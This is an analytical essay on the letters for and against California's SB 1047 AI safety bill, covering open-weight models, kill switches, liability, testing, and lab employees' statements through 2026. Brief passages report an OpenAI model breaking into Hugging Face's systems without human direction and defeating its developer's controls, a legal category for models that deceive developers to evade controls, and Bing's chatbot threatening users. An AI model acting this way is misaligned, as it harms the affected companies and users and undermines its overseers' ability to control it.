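Many opponents wanted to regulate what people do with AI rather than the underlying models. In NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), a coalition acknowledged that supporters had amended the bill in good faith but argued that its fundamental problem remained: "it regulates model development instead of misuse".

The academics asked what the "application" would be if a criminal used a model to cause massive damage. A terrorist will not follow rules for AI applications, and there may be no business between the terrorist and the developer for the state to regulate. The signers agreed that people who deploy AI in dangerous settings should also bear responsibility, and noted that SB 1047 would not prevent this. Their argument fits the harms the bill was written for. It would be less persuasive for ordinary accidents, such as a hospital using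 a model badly, because the hospital knows more about its patients than the developer does, but SB 1047 would rarely have applied to such accidents.

Critics also objected that the science of testing was too immature to put into law. The academics pointed out that developers had already committed to such tests at the AI summit in Seoul earlier that year. The companies had agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, check their models against them, and, as a last resort, not develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds. The bill did not prescribe a testing method, so the academics expected its requirements to develop along with the science.

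After the veto, Newsom asked three academic and policy leaders for a report on how the state should govern AI. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) partly agreed with the bill's opponents, conceding a "lack of rigorous science of AI evaluation", but recommended policies that would produce more evidence. That recommendation is closer to the professors' position, although it does not imply that companies should be liable for failing tests that may be unreliable.

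Many of the signers worked with open-weight models daily and acknowledged that such models make some research possible, but they worried that a company cannot take back published weights. They compared the decision to publish with that of researchers in other fields who conclude that a project is too risky to pursue. Under SB 1047, they wrote, companies would "still make these decisions alone" but would be accountable if harm followed.

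The bill banned the release of a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so the Attorney General could have asked a court to block a release before anyone was hurt. This power would have mattered most for open-weight models, because an order issued after the weights were published would have come too late.

*What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a page from the bill's campaign, said developers could open-source a covered model after testing its safety and making a reasonable judgment about the risk. That judgment had to include the risk from copies modified by other people. TIME reported that Wiener had limited the original developer's liability for heavily modified versions by treating them as new models. But a version fine-tuned with less than the threshold amount of computing still counted as a derivative of the original, and removing a model's safeguards usually takes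 far less computing than that.

A company publishing its weights would therefore have had to judge whether the model would be acceptably safe after someone hostile had retrained it. Critics were right that this would give companies a reason to hold back some open releases. The academics accepted this consequence, writing that it "would not be a bad thing" if developers thought more carefully before releasing, so the two sides disagreed over how much openness was worth giving up.

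### Which claims were within the signers' expertise

Three of the four August signers are computer scientists, and their signatures carry the most weight on technical questions, such as whether AI agents will soon act without human direction and whether companies can test for dangerous abilities. Even on these questions their expertise is partial, since whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon also depends on biology, access to materials and what currently stops people from trying.

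The legal claims in the August letter rested mainly on Lessig. The letter argued that California had to act because Congress was gridlocked and the Supreme Court had ended "Chevron deference", a doctrine under which courts accepted a federal agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The end of that doctrine was a sound reason to expect less from federal agencies. The claim about Congress has also held up, since Congress had still not passed Grassley's whistleblower bill two years later. Five signers of the September letter gave their title as professor of law, yet the errors in both letters are about what the bill covered, not about AI.

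Nobody on either list gave economics as their field, although both letters make economic predictions. The August signers wrote that the bill would strengthen public confidence in AI, which they said was falling. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians in which 31 percent were "worried" about generative AI and 17 percent "pessimistic", while 27 percent were "optimistic" and 11 percent "excited". These results show a divided public, but a single survey cannot show that confidence was falling. Because Newsom vetoed the bill, nobody can check whether it would have helped or whether any startup would have left.

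Other claims in the August letter are rhetorical. The professors wrote that California had fewer regulations on potentially catastrophic AI systems than on "sandwich shops or hairdressers", but gave no count or source. That may be true of rules written for AI, but general negligence law already applied, as the academics acknowledged a month later. The professors also blamed the "horrific" results at Boeing on regulators who let the industry regulate itself. None of the four specializes in aviation safety, and it is unclear how closely aircraft certification resembles AI model testing.

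### The forecasts

In their August letter, the professors wrote that removing the bill's basic measures would be "a historic mistake" that would become "even more evident within a year" as companies released more capable systems. They also saw "a real possibility" that, without appropriate precautions, some catastrophic risks could emerge "within years, rather than decades".

More capable systems did arrive within the year. In March 2025, Bommasani and colleagues listed OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 among the leading models. In their final report, in June 2025, they warned that powerful AI without proper safeguards could cause "severe and, in some cases, potentially irreversible harms". Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor who had opposed SB 1047 and whose objections Bengio had answered in public, was one of the three people who led the work. Her role makes it hard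 to dismiss the warning as the view of the bill's supporters, although Bengio and Lessig were among the reviewers of the draft.

Jackson (2025) reported in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say* that evidence of models contributing to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks had grown between the March draft and the final report, with developers noting "capability jumps".

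Skeptics can use the same evidence. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that experts disagree about how likely these harms are, and they took no position on any bill. The companies reported the capability jumps without SB 1047 in force, so an opponent could argue that voluntary testing was working. A better result on a developer's test also does not by itself show that a real attack is likely.

Legislators' behavior is mixed evidence too. In 2025 the Senate, which had split over SB 1047, passed SB 53 37–0, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called the new bill "much narrower than its predecessor". Amendments to SB 53 removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The unanimous vote may reflect the bill's modest demands more than a change of mind about the danger. If SB 1047 was the bare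 minimum for effective regulation, California still lacks effective regulation.

The strongest evidence for the professors' position came in the summer of 2026, after their one-year deadline, when the OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face. SB 1047 would have required developers to tell the state when a covered model's unrequested behavior, or a critical failure of its controls, demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The break-in would plausibly have qualified if the model was large enough to be covered, though OpenAI could have disputed that it increased that risk.

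SB 53 sets a higher bar. By the committee's account, most incidents count only if they cause death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The vetoed bill might therefore have entitled the state to an official report that SB 53 does not. The break-in became public anyway, so the gap mattered less in this instance.

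As for the second forecast, no publicly known incident since August 2024 has caused mass casualties or $500 million in damage in any of the ways SB 1047 described. Two years without a catastrophe are weak evidence that the professors were wrong. If the chance of a catastrophe were 10 percent a year, two years would still pass without one 81 percent of the time, compared with 99.8 percent of the time if the chance were 0.1 percent a year. Someone who thought these two estimates equally likely in 2024 should now give the higher one a probability of about 45 percent. The relevant period is also shorter than two years, because the professors worried most about models larger than any that existed when they wrote.

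The second forecast is hard to refute because the professors gave no probability or date and predicted what could happen without appropriate precautions. Companies did take some precautions, so supporters can credit those precautions for the absence of disasters, while opponents can take that absence as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. The Hugging Face break-in does support one part of the professors' case. They had warned about agents that take significant actions without human direction, and within two years one had broken into another company's systems.

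## The researchers' letters against the bill

Bengio and Hinton urged California to pass SB 1047, but other AI researchers opposed it. Academics at nine California universities signed a statement against the bill in early August 2024, and by mid-September a letter asking Newsom to veto it had 228 signature entries. The researchers' main fear was that large companies would stop publishing the open-weight models that much university work depends on. That fear was reasonable, and the August amendments addressed only part of it. Several of the other objections described an earlier version of the bill.

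### Three texts

CalChamber, the news service of the California Chamber of Commerce, reported the academics' statement in the week of 6 August. Faculty, postdoctoral researchers and graduate students from seven University of California campuses had signed it, along with postdoctoral researchers and graduate students from the University of Southern California and Stanford. The Chamber, which led the business coalition against the bill, did not say how many people signed. The signers called the bill's public benefits "questionable, unscientific, and hypothetical". They expected the bill to discourage companies from releasing open-weight models, and thought its exemptions for such models would help only in the near term. They also objected that forecasting AI risks and testing for dangerous capabilities were not yet scientific.

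On 6 August Li (2024), a computer scientist whom the press calls the "godmother of AI", made a similar case on her own in a commentary for *Fortune*. She predicted that SB 1047 would hurt universities, the public sector and small companies, which already lagged behind the technology giants. She argued that the bill would punish developers for other people's misuse, deter open-source programmers with its "kill switch" requirement and reduce students' access to the models they study, yet would not address bias or deepfakes. She said she was not against regulating AI and offered to help Wiener write a better law.

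Li also ran a startup, World Labs, which had raised $230 million according to Fortune (2024). TIME reported that its backers included Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that campaigned against the bill. The bill would probably not have applied to World Labs directly, because the company could hardly have spent $100 million on a single training run. Readers might still have wanted to know about the connection, but the note introducing Li's article described her only as a computer scientist. Bengio's reply, in the same magazine nine days later, included a note that Wiener's office had facilitated it.

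The third text, *Open Letter*, subtitled "Please Veto Senate Bill 1047", was still open for signatures in mid-September. The letter is under 150 words long, misspells Wiener's name and cites no provision of the bill. Its signers wrote that SB 1047 would "stifle open-source AI development" and chill investment and small business, and that they would accept regulation "grounded in evidence". Most of the arguments are in the short messages to Newsom that many signers added.

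The 228 entries can be roughly sorted by the titles printed beside the names, but a few are borderline and a few people appear twice.

| Type of signer | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Founders and executives | 113 | 50% |
| Company researchers and engineers | 27 | 12% |
| Academics and students | 21 | 9% |
| Investors | 19 | 8% |
| Policy staff | 14 | 6% |
| Other or unclear | 34 | 15% |

The letter looks academic at first because its list of signatories begins with three Berkeley professors, Ion Stoica, Joseph Gonzalez and Matei Zaharia. The list does not mention that Stoica and Zaharia also co-founded Databricks, a data company that publishes open-weight models. The 21 academics on the list include Surya Ganguli of Stanford and Yann LeCun, who signed with his New York University title. Ten of the 21 are professors or lecturers, and eight are students.

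Nine entries come from the startup Kindo, seven from Black Forest Labs, which publishes image-generating models, and five from the Abundance Institute, a policy group. Three of the investors work for Andreessen Horowitz or its cryptocurrency fund. Only five entries name OpenAI, Google or Meta as the signer's employer.

### The industry letters

Two industry groups had already made many of the same arguments. One was the AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta launched with more than 50 other founding members and collaborators. AI Alliance material lists the University of California, Berkeley and Cornell among them, but a university's membership does not show that its researchers opposed the bill. The group's statement, first published in May 2024, is the most technical of the texts against SB 1047. In it, the group asked legislators to limit a developer's duties to models the developer controls,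 and the final bill did so for the shutdown duty.

The startup incubator Y Combinator wrote to lawmakers together with a group of startups. ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* reported over 140 companies, while The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill in California* (2024) reported more than 130 startup founders. They objected to liability for misuse, a threshold that might soon look arbitrary, vague terms, and the kill switch, which they thought could become a "de facto ban on open-source AI development". Many of these founders build products on models that larger companies give away, so they had a clear interest in the matter.

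### Open-weight models and university research

Gonzalez made the main objection in his message to Newsom. He wrote that the bill would "kill open-source development of models", which AI research, including safety research, needs.

The researchers reasoned that universities cannot pay for the largest training runs, so academics depend on companies to publish the weights of their models. To study why a model gives a dangerous answer, or how easily someone could strip out its safeguards, they have to examine and alter the model itself, which a chat window does not allow. A company earns little by publishing weights, and under SB 1047 it could have faced a lawsuit if the published model contributed to a disaster. Siddhartha Jain, a research scientist at Nvidia, told Newsom that the bill would make open releases "far too risky" for the organizations that researchers rely on.

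No published open-weight model was yet large enough for the bill to cover, as supporters could point out, so the California academics complained that the exemptions were only near-term. The AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* conceded that no openly available model had used 10^26 operations, but predicted that the law would "freeze open-source AI development at the 2024 level".

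That forecast fitted the spring text better than the final one. According to the AI Alliance, the spring bill covered models trained with 10^26 operations and also models of similar performance. Training methods improve, so matching an older model's performance costs less each year. A cheap model released in 2027 might therefore have come under the law because it was as good as the best models of 2024. The final text had no performance test, and its $100 million condition meant that the computing limit for newly trained models would have risen as computing got cheaper.

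The academics' objection is still persuasive as a claim about how far behind researchers would be. If companies' spending on their best models grew faster than prices fell, open models too cheap for the bill to cover would fall further behind each year even as they improved. That would matter little to a linguist who needs a decent model of English, but a lot to someone studying the dangers of the newest systems, the ones SB 1047 was about.

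Groups that publish open models were less hostile to the bill than the signers of the veto letter. Mozilla (2024), Hugging Face and EleutherAI, a research group that trains open models, wrote to Wiener on 8 August that they supported the aim of responsible development but saw "significant room" for improvement. After the amendments, Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) welcomed many of the changes but objected that the Board of Frontier Models would oversee the computing thresholds with no legal duty to relax them as AI proved safe. This danger was smaller than it sounds, because regulators could not have lowered the $100 million condition and so could not have used the thresholds to bring cheaply trained new models under the law.

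Bengio (2024) answered Li on 15 August in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, writing that he had supported open source all his life but did not think it good in every circumstance. As an example, he described an open-source model that people were using on a massive scale to generate child pornography. This violated the developer's terms of use, but nobody could take the model back. The example shows why developers should think before releasing a model, but not that SB 1047 would have helped, because image generators of that period cost far less than $100 million to train. He is more convincing when he argues that a democratic process should weigh the risks and benefits of open models, because otherwise the most reckless company would decide for everyone.

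Bengio wrote that for models much more advanced than today's, complying with the bill would not be "a trivial box-checking exercise". He and Gonzalez therefore agreed that the law would make some open releases harder, but Bengio did not accept a prediction as strong as "kill".

Li raised another worry about universities. Academic models were too small for the bill to cover, but she feared that this would change if governments invested in public-sector AI as heavily as she hoped. She was right that the bill could have applied to universities, since it didn't exempt them. But the case for an exemption seems weak, because a university that spent more than $100 million on a single model could afford to test it, and a thief could misuse its model as easily as a company's.

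The bill also offered academics access to a planned public computing cluster, later called CalCompute, which Li's article does not mention. The California Senate Judiciary Committee described the cluster as a way to widen participation in AI development, which is close to the public investment Li called for. By late August the offer had shrunk. The R Street Institute and the other groups in its coalition complained that legislators had reduced CalCompute to a feasibility study. Academics who wanted computing power had less reason to support the final bill than the original, even though the final bill was less strict on open models.

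### The "kill switch"

Li wrote that every model above the threshold would have to include a "kill switch", and that developers would hesitate to build on programs that someone might delete. Her conclusion would follow if the bill required a kill switch for open-weight models. A company cannot stop a model running on a student's own computer, so a duty to stop it would amount to a ban on publishing the weights. Only some versions of the bill contained such a duty.

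| Date (2024) | Text or claim |
|---|---|
| May | The AI Alliance says developers must be able to halt a covered model and all its derivatives, and that the bill does not explain how this would work for open models |
| 20 May | Wiener says the duty ends once a developer has open-sourced the model |
| 6 August | Li says all models above the threshold must include a kill switch |
| Around 7 August | TIME reports that the amended text exempts developers once a model leaves their control |
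| 22 August | The final text covers the training run, and the model and its derivatives only where the developer controls them |

The AI Alliance had a fair complaint in May, since a developer reading the spring text could reasonably have wanted more than a senator's assurance. Wiener (2024) gave that assurance in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* and invited further amendments. The exemption was in the bill by the time Li wrote, but her article does not mention it. Gary Marcus, who later signed the academics' letter for the bill, corrected her in *Dear Fei-Fei*, writing that as he understood the latest version, the requirement did not apply to open-source models outside the original developer's control. Bengio added that legislators had designed the exemption to make compliance possible for open-source developers.

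Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* lists the kill switch claim among four significant false claims by opponents, and notes that legislators changed the bill partly to accommodate some of them. The mistaken reading may therefore have been useful, because the final text left much less room for it.

Critics had a better case against two related duties. CalChamber pointed out that operators of computing clusters would also have needed a way to shut down a customer's work in an emergency. A university lab running an open model on rented machines could have lost access as a result, though cloud companies can usually suspend a customer under their own contracts. The other duty required developers to assess a model's risks before releasing it, including what others might do with it. In Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*, the law professor Mark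 Lemley said that companies releasing open models could not track the changes other people made or be sure that an "off switch" worked. The final text did not require an off switch on copies that others ran, but the difficulty of tracking changes still affected the risk assessment.

In September the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) still listed "kill switches and full shutdown mandates" among the bill's faults in its request for a veto. That description was accurate for models that companies ran on their own servers, but by then the objection no longer applied to open-source models.

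### The science of forecasts and tests

Caltech researchers who opposed the bill said it was "virtually impossible" to show that no use of a model could cause catastrophic harm. Brookings agreed that nobody could be that confident, because it is hard to discover everything a large model can do, but said the bill did not require such confidence.

The spring version of the bill came closer to requiring a guarantee against misuse. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047* argued that, under its "limited duty exemption," developers would have to guarantee before training that nobody could misuse their model. The AI Alliance added that a model could fail the test because of a dangerous ability that appeared only after outside experts had modified it. No company could have certified this about a model it had not yet trained. The final text dropped the exemption and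 required reasonable care instead.

The academics' complaint that the science was too weak still applies without the word "guarantee". If a developer tests whether a model helps with biological weapons and finds that it doesn't, the developer may have asked the wrong questions. If the model does help, the developer still does not know whether that help would matter to a real attacker. The final bill nevertheless would have banned the release of a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and courts would have judged the company's decision using tests that could overstate or understate the risk. Danielle Fong, a chief executive who signed the veto letter, told Newsom that it was impossible to simulate everything a model might do and that "reasonable care" was not clear enough.

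Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, wrote in one of the messages that companies would have to guess what a court would find reasonable, and the safest guess would be to do what everyone else does. A company that tried a new safety method would risk liability if it failed, so the law would produce a "monoculture" in AI safety. The bill partly supported this reading, because a court would have weighed how a company's protocol compared with those of similar developers. But the court would also have considered the protocol's quality, and no factor was conclusive. A company could have defended an unusual method by recording why it expected the method to work better. Carmakers already face the same incentive under negligence law, and they still invent safety features.

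Some critics thought the forecasts, more than the tests, were unscientific. The coalition that included the R Street Institute called mass-casualty harms "entirely theoretical" and cited research concluding that large language models cannot learn independently or acquire new skills. That research was irrelevant to most of the bill, since a model can give a terrorist useful instructions without learning anything new. The lack of real examples is better evidence for the critics' view, but it mostly concerns older and weaker models, while the bill was about future ones.

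Supporters answered, as the professors' letters had, that companies had already promised such tests. Bengio made the same point in his reply to Li and noted that the bill let developers assess their own risks. He then wrote, "We cannot let corporations grade their own homework". These two statements are consistent only because SB 1047 would have added oversight by an outside auditor and the Attorney General to the company's own assessment. Even so, an auditor can check that a company ran its tests without knowing whether they were the right ones.

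Zachary Kallenborn, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told Newsom that AI risks were worth worrying about but needed to be better understood before they were regulated. He did not explain who would supply the evidence. If companies run the relevant tests and keep the results private, outside scientists will learn slowly however long the legislature waits. SB 1047 would have required companies to publish redacted protocols and audit reports, so it might have helped provide the evidence its critics said was missing.

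### Liability for other people's misuse

Li wrote that SB 1047 would hold a model's original developer liable for its misuse, along with the person who misused it, even though no developer can predict every use. Marcus replied that the bill covered only specific and serious harms and required reasonable safeguards, not perfect ones. The final text supports Marcus on the main point. A developer that followed its protocol and took reasonable care would not be liable under the bill if a fraudster used its covered model to steal $50,000.

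The objection is stronger if it is about how the same duty affects different companies. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for suspicious customers, close their accounts and correct a fault after release. An open-weight developer has to take all its precautions in advance. The same standard of reasonable care would therefore have been harder for an open developer to meet, and perhaps ruled out some releases entirely. Bengio would call this appropriate, since a release that nobody can correct is riskier. But companies that share their models would bear the burden, and researchers elsewhere would lose the benefit of those models.

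The signers' analogies are less persuasive. One compared the bill to blaming carmakers for criminals who use cars badly, and another to regulating hammers. A criminal gets about the same help from one car as from any other, and SB 1047 excluded comparable cases, where the developer's model did not materially contribute to the harm. Whether a powerful model is more like a car or a stock of explosives, which the seller has to keep secure, depends on how much it would help an attacker, but the signers assumed an answer.

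Two other signers asked for the protection that internet companies have under Section 230, a 1996 federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. One, Varun Mathur, argued that a model is a compression of existing data, so its developer is only a distributor. Courts had not settled whether Section 230 covers text that a model generates. Mathur's argument also does not show that the protection would be wise for weapons.

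After the August amendments, some industry groups kept describing the bill's older standard. On 23 August the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) published a coalition letter that warned of risks to developers "for failing to guarantee against harmful uses" by third parties. In September the Chamber of Commerce complained of liability "regardless of culpability". By then the bill required reasonable care, so a company would be liable for a catastrophe only if it was at fault.

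### Rules for uses or for models

Ganguli told Newsom to "regulate use cases" and not to make people scared of releasing open models. One person may use a model to draft a letter and another may use the same model for advice on a drug dose, and only the business deploying it knows which. Rules for uses can treat these cases differently, and they do not depend on a count of computing operations that may mean little in five years. Arun Rao, an adjunct professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave deepfake impersonation and self-driving car crashes as examples. In both cases, there is an identifiable person or business to hold responsible.

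Another signer, John Twigg, proposed regulating applications, such as bioterrorism and fraud, instead of the tools. California already punishes both. Tougher penalties or more policing may work against fraud, because the state can catch many fraudsters and compensate their victims. But a longer sentence will not deter someone willing to start an epidemic. That is why supporters of the bill wanted to place a duty on developers, as the academics explained in their September letter.

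SB 1047 did not have to deal with every harm from AI, because the legislature was also working on other bills. This weakens Li's complaint that it ignored bias and deepfakes. The R Street Institute's coalition, which also opposed SB 1047, wrote that lawmakers had advanced a number of bills holding bad actors directly responsible. Marcus added that Li had proposed no alternative for weapons, large cyberattacks or autonomous crimes. Her article offers principles for AI policy but does not say how to prevent a mass-casualty attack.

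### Which predictions anyone can check

Most of the opponents' predictions were about what would happen if SB 1047 became law, so the veto made them impossible to test. The boldest came from Encina Advisors, a consultancy whose analysts concluded that substantial parts of the state's AI industry would close or leave, according to the California Chamber of Commerce's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy/Industry, Study Concludes* (2024). They counted 111,259 employees in one AI-related sector, with total wages of $24 billion and about $1.86 billion in state income tax. Those figures do not show how much of the sector California would have lost, especially since the bill would not have applied to most of these companies.

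Jeffrey Quesnelle, a founder of Nous Research, which develops open models, told Newsom that the company had begun moving its offices out of California because of SB 1047. If Nous left even after the veto, the bill was probably not its main reason. If it stayed, that would be consistent with either his account or a threat he never meant to carry out.

SB 1047 would have covered every open-weight model that passed both of its thresholds, so counting those releases is a useful way to estimate how much was at stake for open models, though not how many releases the bill would have stopped. Had Newsom signed it, researchers could have compared releases of models just above $100 million in training costs with those just below, before and after the law took effect. A sharp drop only above $100 million would have supported Gonzalez.

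SB 53 does not test the critics' predictions, because it leaves out the provisions they expected to do the damage. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, SB 1047 required shutdown capabilities and outside audits and banned the release of models with an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. SB 53 has none of these provisions, and its maximum penalty is about a tenth of what the vetoed bill allowed for a first violation involving a $100 million model. Continued open releases under SB 53 would not refute the critics of 2024, because a company that publishes weights takes on far less legal risk than it would have under SB 1047. A decline in open releases would not confirm their predictions either, since a company may keep its weights private just to earn more from them.

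SB 53 does allow a test of a narrower claim, that safety rules and paperwork alone would drive companies away. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which both signed the R Street coalition's veto letter, also opposed SB 53, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Large developers have had to publish and follow a safety framework since January 2026, so if those groups were right about the paperwork, departures should begin to appear.

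Brian Holtz, a software engineer at Walmart, wrote in a message to Newsom that "AI panic will look silly by 2028", a forecast that does not depend on any law.

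## Lab employees' letters when the employer disagreed and when it agreed

Few employees of OpenAI, Google or Meta signed the letter asking Newsom to veto SB 1047, and their companies were already lobbying against the bill. In September 2024, more than a hundred current and former lab employees asked Newsom to sign the bill. About a third of them worked for a company that opposed it. In July 2026, ten times as many employees signed a letter that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed, but they asked for much less.

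### Where the companies stood in 2024

Meta, Google and OpenAI opposed SB 1047. In letters that The Markup quotes, Meta told lawmakers the bill would "deter AI innovation in California", and Google warned that it would make the state "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. OpenAI announced its opposition in August, about a week before the final votes, and also said the bill would slow innovation, as Axios reported.

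Google's warning is hard to reconcile with the bill's scope, because the bill would still have covered a company that left California but kept its customers there.

Anthropic published its assessment on 21 August, after legislators had made many of the changes it wanted. Amodei, its chief executive, judged that the bill's benefits "likely" outweighed its costs. He wrote that parts of it could "meaningfully improve our ability to prevent serious risks", but that others still seemed "concerning or ambiguous". He thought companies could manage the compliance burden and doubted that Congress would act in time. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* said the bill had Anthropic's support, which overstates Amodei's position because he had said he was not certain.

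Elon Musk, whose company xAI trains the Grok models, backed the bill, as did Imbue, a smaller developer. *Support for SB 1047*, a page from the bill's campaign, quotes Imbue describing itself as one of the few companies that "may in the future develop models" the bill would cover. Imbue risked little by supporting the bill, because it would not have to comply until it developed such a model. Musk had more to lose, since xAI was already competing to build the largest models. But he was also a rival of OpenAI, which would have had to follow the same rules, so his support was not disinterested.

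### Two former OpenAI employees answer their old company

Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, who had signed the right-to-warn letter, wrote to Newsom and the leaders of the two houses on 22 August. In their *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers (2024)*, they said they had joined OpenAI to make its systems safe and resigned because they "lost trust that it would safely, honestly, and responsibly develop its AI systems". They were therefore "disappointed but not surprised" that the company was lobbying against SB 1047.

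Much of Kokotajlo and Saunders's letter lists reasons not to rely on OpenAI's promises. They began with the exit agreements that had threatened departing staff with the loss of their equity. They also wrote that OpenAI had released GPT-4 in India too early, "in direct violation" of its internal safety procedures, and that Bing's chatbot, which used OpenAI's technology, had threatened users. They said OpenAI claimed to have strict security despite a major breach, had fired a colleague partly for raising security concerns, and had lost prominent safety researchers.

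The two linked nearly all of these accusations to press reports or public statements, so the letter gave lawmakers little new information, but it did put the names of two former insiders behind the reports. The accusation about India is the most serious because it concerns the breach of a specific internal rule. It seems to be a sharper version of the complaint about Bing that Kokotajlo had made in June, which Microsoft denied at the time.

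Kokotajlo and Saunders conceded that none of these incidents had caused a catastrophe, but wrote that this was only because nobody had yet built a truly dangerous system. They left readers to infer that a company careless with weak models would also be careless with strong ones. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 is evidence against one reply OpenAI could have made, that it would tighten its rules as the risks grew. By then its models were far more capable, and its controls still failed to contain them.

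Kokotajlo and Saunders then responded to OpenAI's objections to the bill. OpenAI preferred federal rules, but the federal proposals it cited did not protect whistleblowers or stop a company from releasing a product that would foreseeably cause a catastrophe. They added that congressional leaders had ruled out meaningful AI regulation, and that if Congress did act, it could override California's law. This is their best argument, because a state law would have done little harm if Congress passed a better one and would have mattered a great deal if Congress passed nothing.

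They dismissed the prediction that developers would leave California by pointing out that OpenAI had made a similar threat over the European Union's AI Act and had stayed. That is some evidence that OpenAI exaggerates, but it is weaker evidence about California, because leaving Europe would have meant losing millions of customers, while moving an office costs much less. Moving would not have freed OpenAI from the bill, though.

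The harshest claim in the letter is that OpenAI's complaints "don't seem in good faith". Kokotajlo and Saunders noted that Altman had repeatedly called for AI regulation, including in testimony to Congress, but opposed it once it was "actually on the table". This doesn't establish bad faith, because someone can want regulation and still think a particular bill is poor. Their comparison with Anthropic is stronger evidence. Anthropic named its concerns, asked for specific changes and reconsidered the bill when legislators made them. Kokotajlo and Saunders disliked some of those changes, but they thought Anthropic had behaved like a company that wants a workable law.

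OpenAI told TechCrunch that it strongly disagreed with this account of its position, according to *Disappointed but not surprised*. Its spokesperson pointed to AI bills in Congress that the company had endorsed, and said rules for the most advanced models should be federal because they affect national security and competitiveness. This is a reasonable view about which government should act, but it does not address the charge that OpenAI broke its own safety procedures or what a state should do if Congress does nothing.

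### The statement of 9 September 2024

On the day the legislature sent SB 1047 to Newsom, current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI published a short statement asking him to sign it. They wrote that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and wider access to biological weapons. They said it was "feasible and appropriate" for the companies to test whether their models could cause severe harm and to put reasonable safeguards in place, and they called the bill a "meaningful step forward".

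Lab employees knew more than almost anyone else about whether testing for dangerous capabilities was feasible. Academics who opposed the bill had argued that such testing was not yet scientific, but the signers, who came from the companies that run these tests, said it could be done. They did not say which tests they meant or how far to trust the results. A company can easily run a test that misses the danger, so the opponents' doubts about the quality of the tests remained.

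The signers also did not mention open-weight models, startups or the choice between state and federal law, although OpenAI had objected that Congress should write the rules. An OpenAI researcher could have agreed with the company on that point and still accepted everything in the statement about risks and tests. Researchers who signed rejected the company's conclusion without having to explain what was wrong with its argument. The signers also did not accuse any employer of misconduct, as Kokotajlo and Saunders had, though both of them signed this milder text too.

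Tech.co counted 113 names at publication, and Axios reported around 120 the same day. The total later passed 125. Besides Kokotajlo and Saunders, the signers included Geoffrey Hinton, formerly of Google Brain; Jan Leike, who had led safety work at OpenAI; Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic; and Rob Keele, the head of legal at xAI.

The San Francisco Standard, which Tech.co quotes, found that 37 of the signers were current employees of companies that opposed the bill.

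| Company | Position on SB 1047 | Signers |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Opposed | 19 current employees of Google DeepMind |
| OpenAI | Opposed | 15 current employees |
| Meta | Opposed | 3 current employees |
| Anthropic | Benefits "likely" outweighed the costs | Included co-founder Chris Olah |
| xAI | Musk in favor | Included head of legal Rob Keele |

Tech.co's headline about workers rebelling against their employers fits only about a third of the 113. The rest worked for a company that did not oppose the bill, had left companies that did, or signed anonymously. Hinton no longer worked for Google, so he was not defying an employer. Olah's request was close to what his company had already said. Anthropic's employees still went further than Amodei, since they asked Newsom to sign the bill and he had only weighed its costs and benefits.

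Fifteen OpenAI employees signed the September statement, whereas only four current OpenAI employees had signed the right-to-warn letter in June, all anonymously. OpenAI's retreat on its exit agreements may have made staff less afraid, although it mainly helped people who had left. The September statement was also easier to sign because it criticized nobody, supported a bill that both houses had passed, and had a hundred other signers. Some signers still withheld their names.

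Only five entries on the veto letter named OpenAI, Google or Meta as the signer's employer. The difference between 37 and five doesn't show that most staff wanted the bill. Employees who agreed with their company's opposition had little reason to sign anything, because the company was already making the case with its own letters and lobbyists. Employees who disagreed had no other way to make their view public, so a letter is likely to attract more of them.

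The statement was also relevant to a complaint by some of Newsom's fellow Democrats. Representative Zoe Lofgren, whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, had written against SB 1047 with seven other California Democrats in the House. Tech.co reported that one of her concerns was that technology experts had not informed the bill. The employees had endorsed a finished text but had not shaped it, so their support did not fully address her concern. But after 9 September it was harder to claim that everyone who understood the technology opposed the bill.

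### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, about a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". The blogger thezvi reproduces its text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

The signers note that the companies themselves believe they may be close to automating AI research. If AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, progress could speed up "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Society might then need to slow AI development to allow time for security measures and stronger oversight. But no company or country wants to slow down alone and fall behind, and nobody yet has the technical and governance tools to coordinate a slowdown. The signers therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop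 those tools.

Stan (2026) pointed out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the signatories do not ask anyone to slow down now. The CNN report carried in ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), however, stated that staff had urged the government to slow the pace of AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, more accurately wrote that they wanted help building the tools to slow AI "if it ever becomes necessary".

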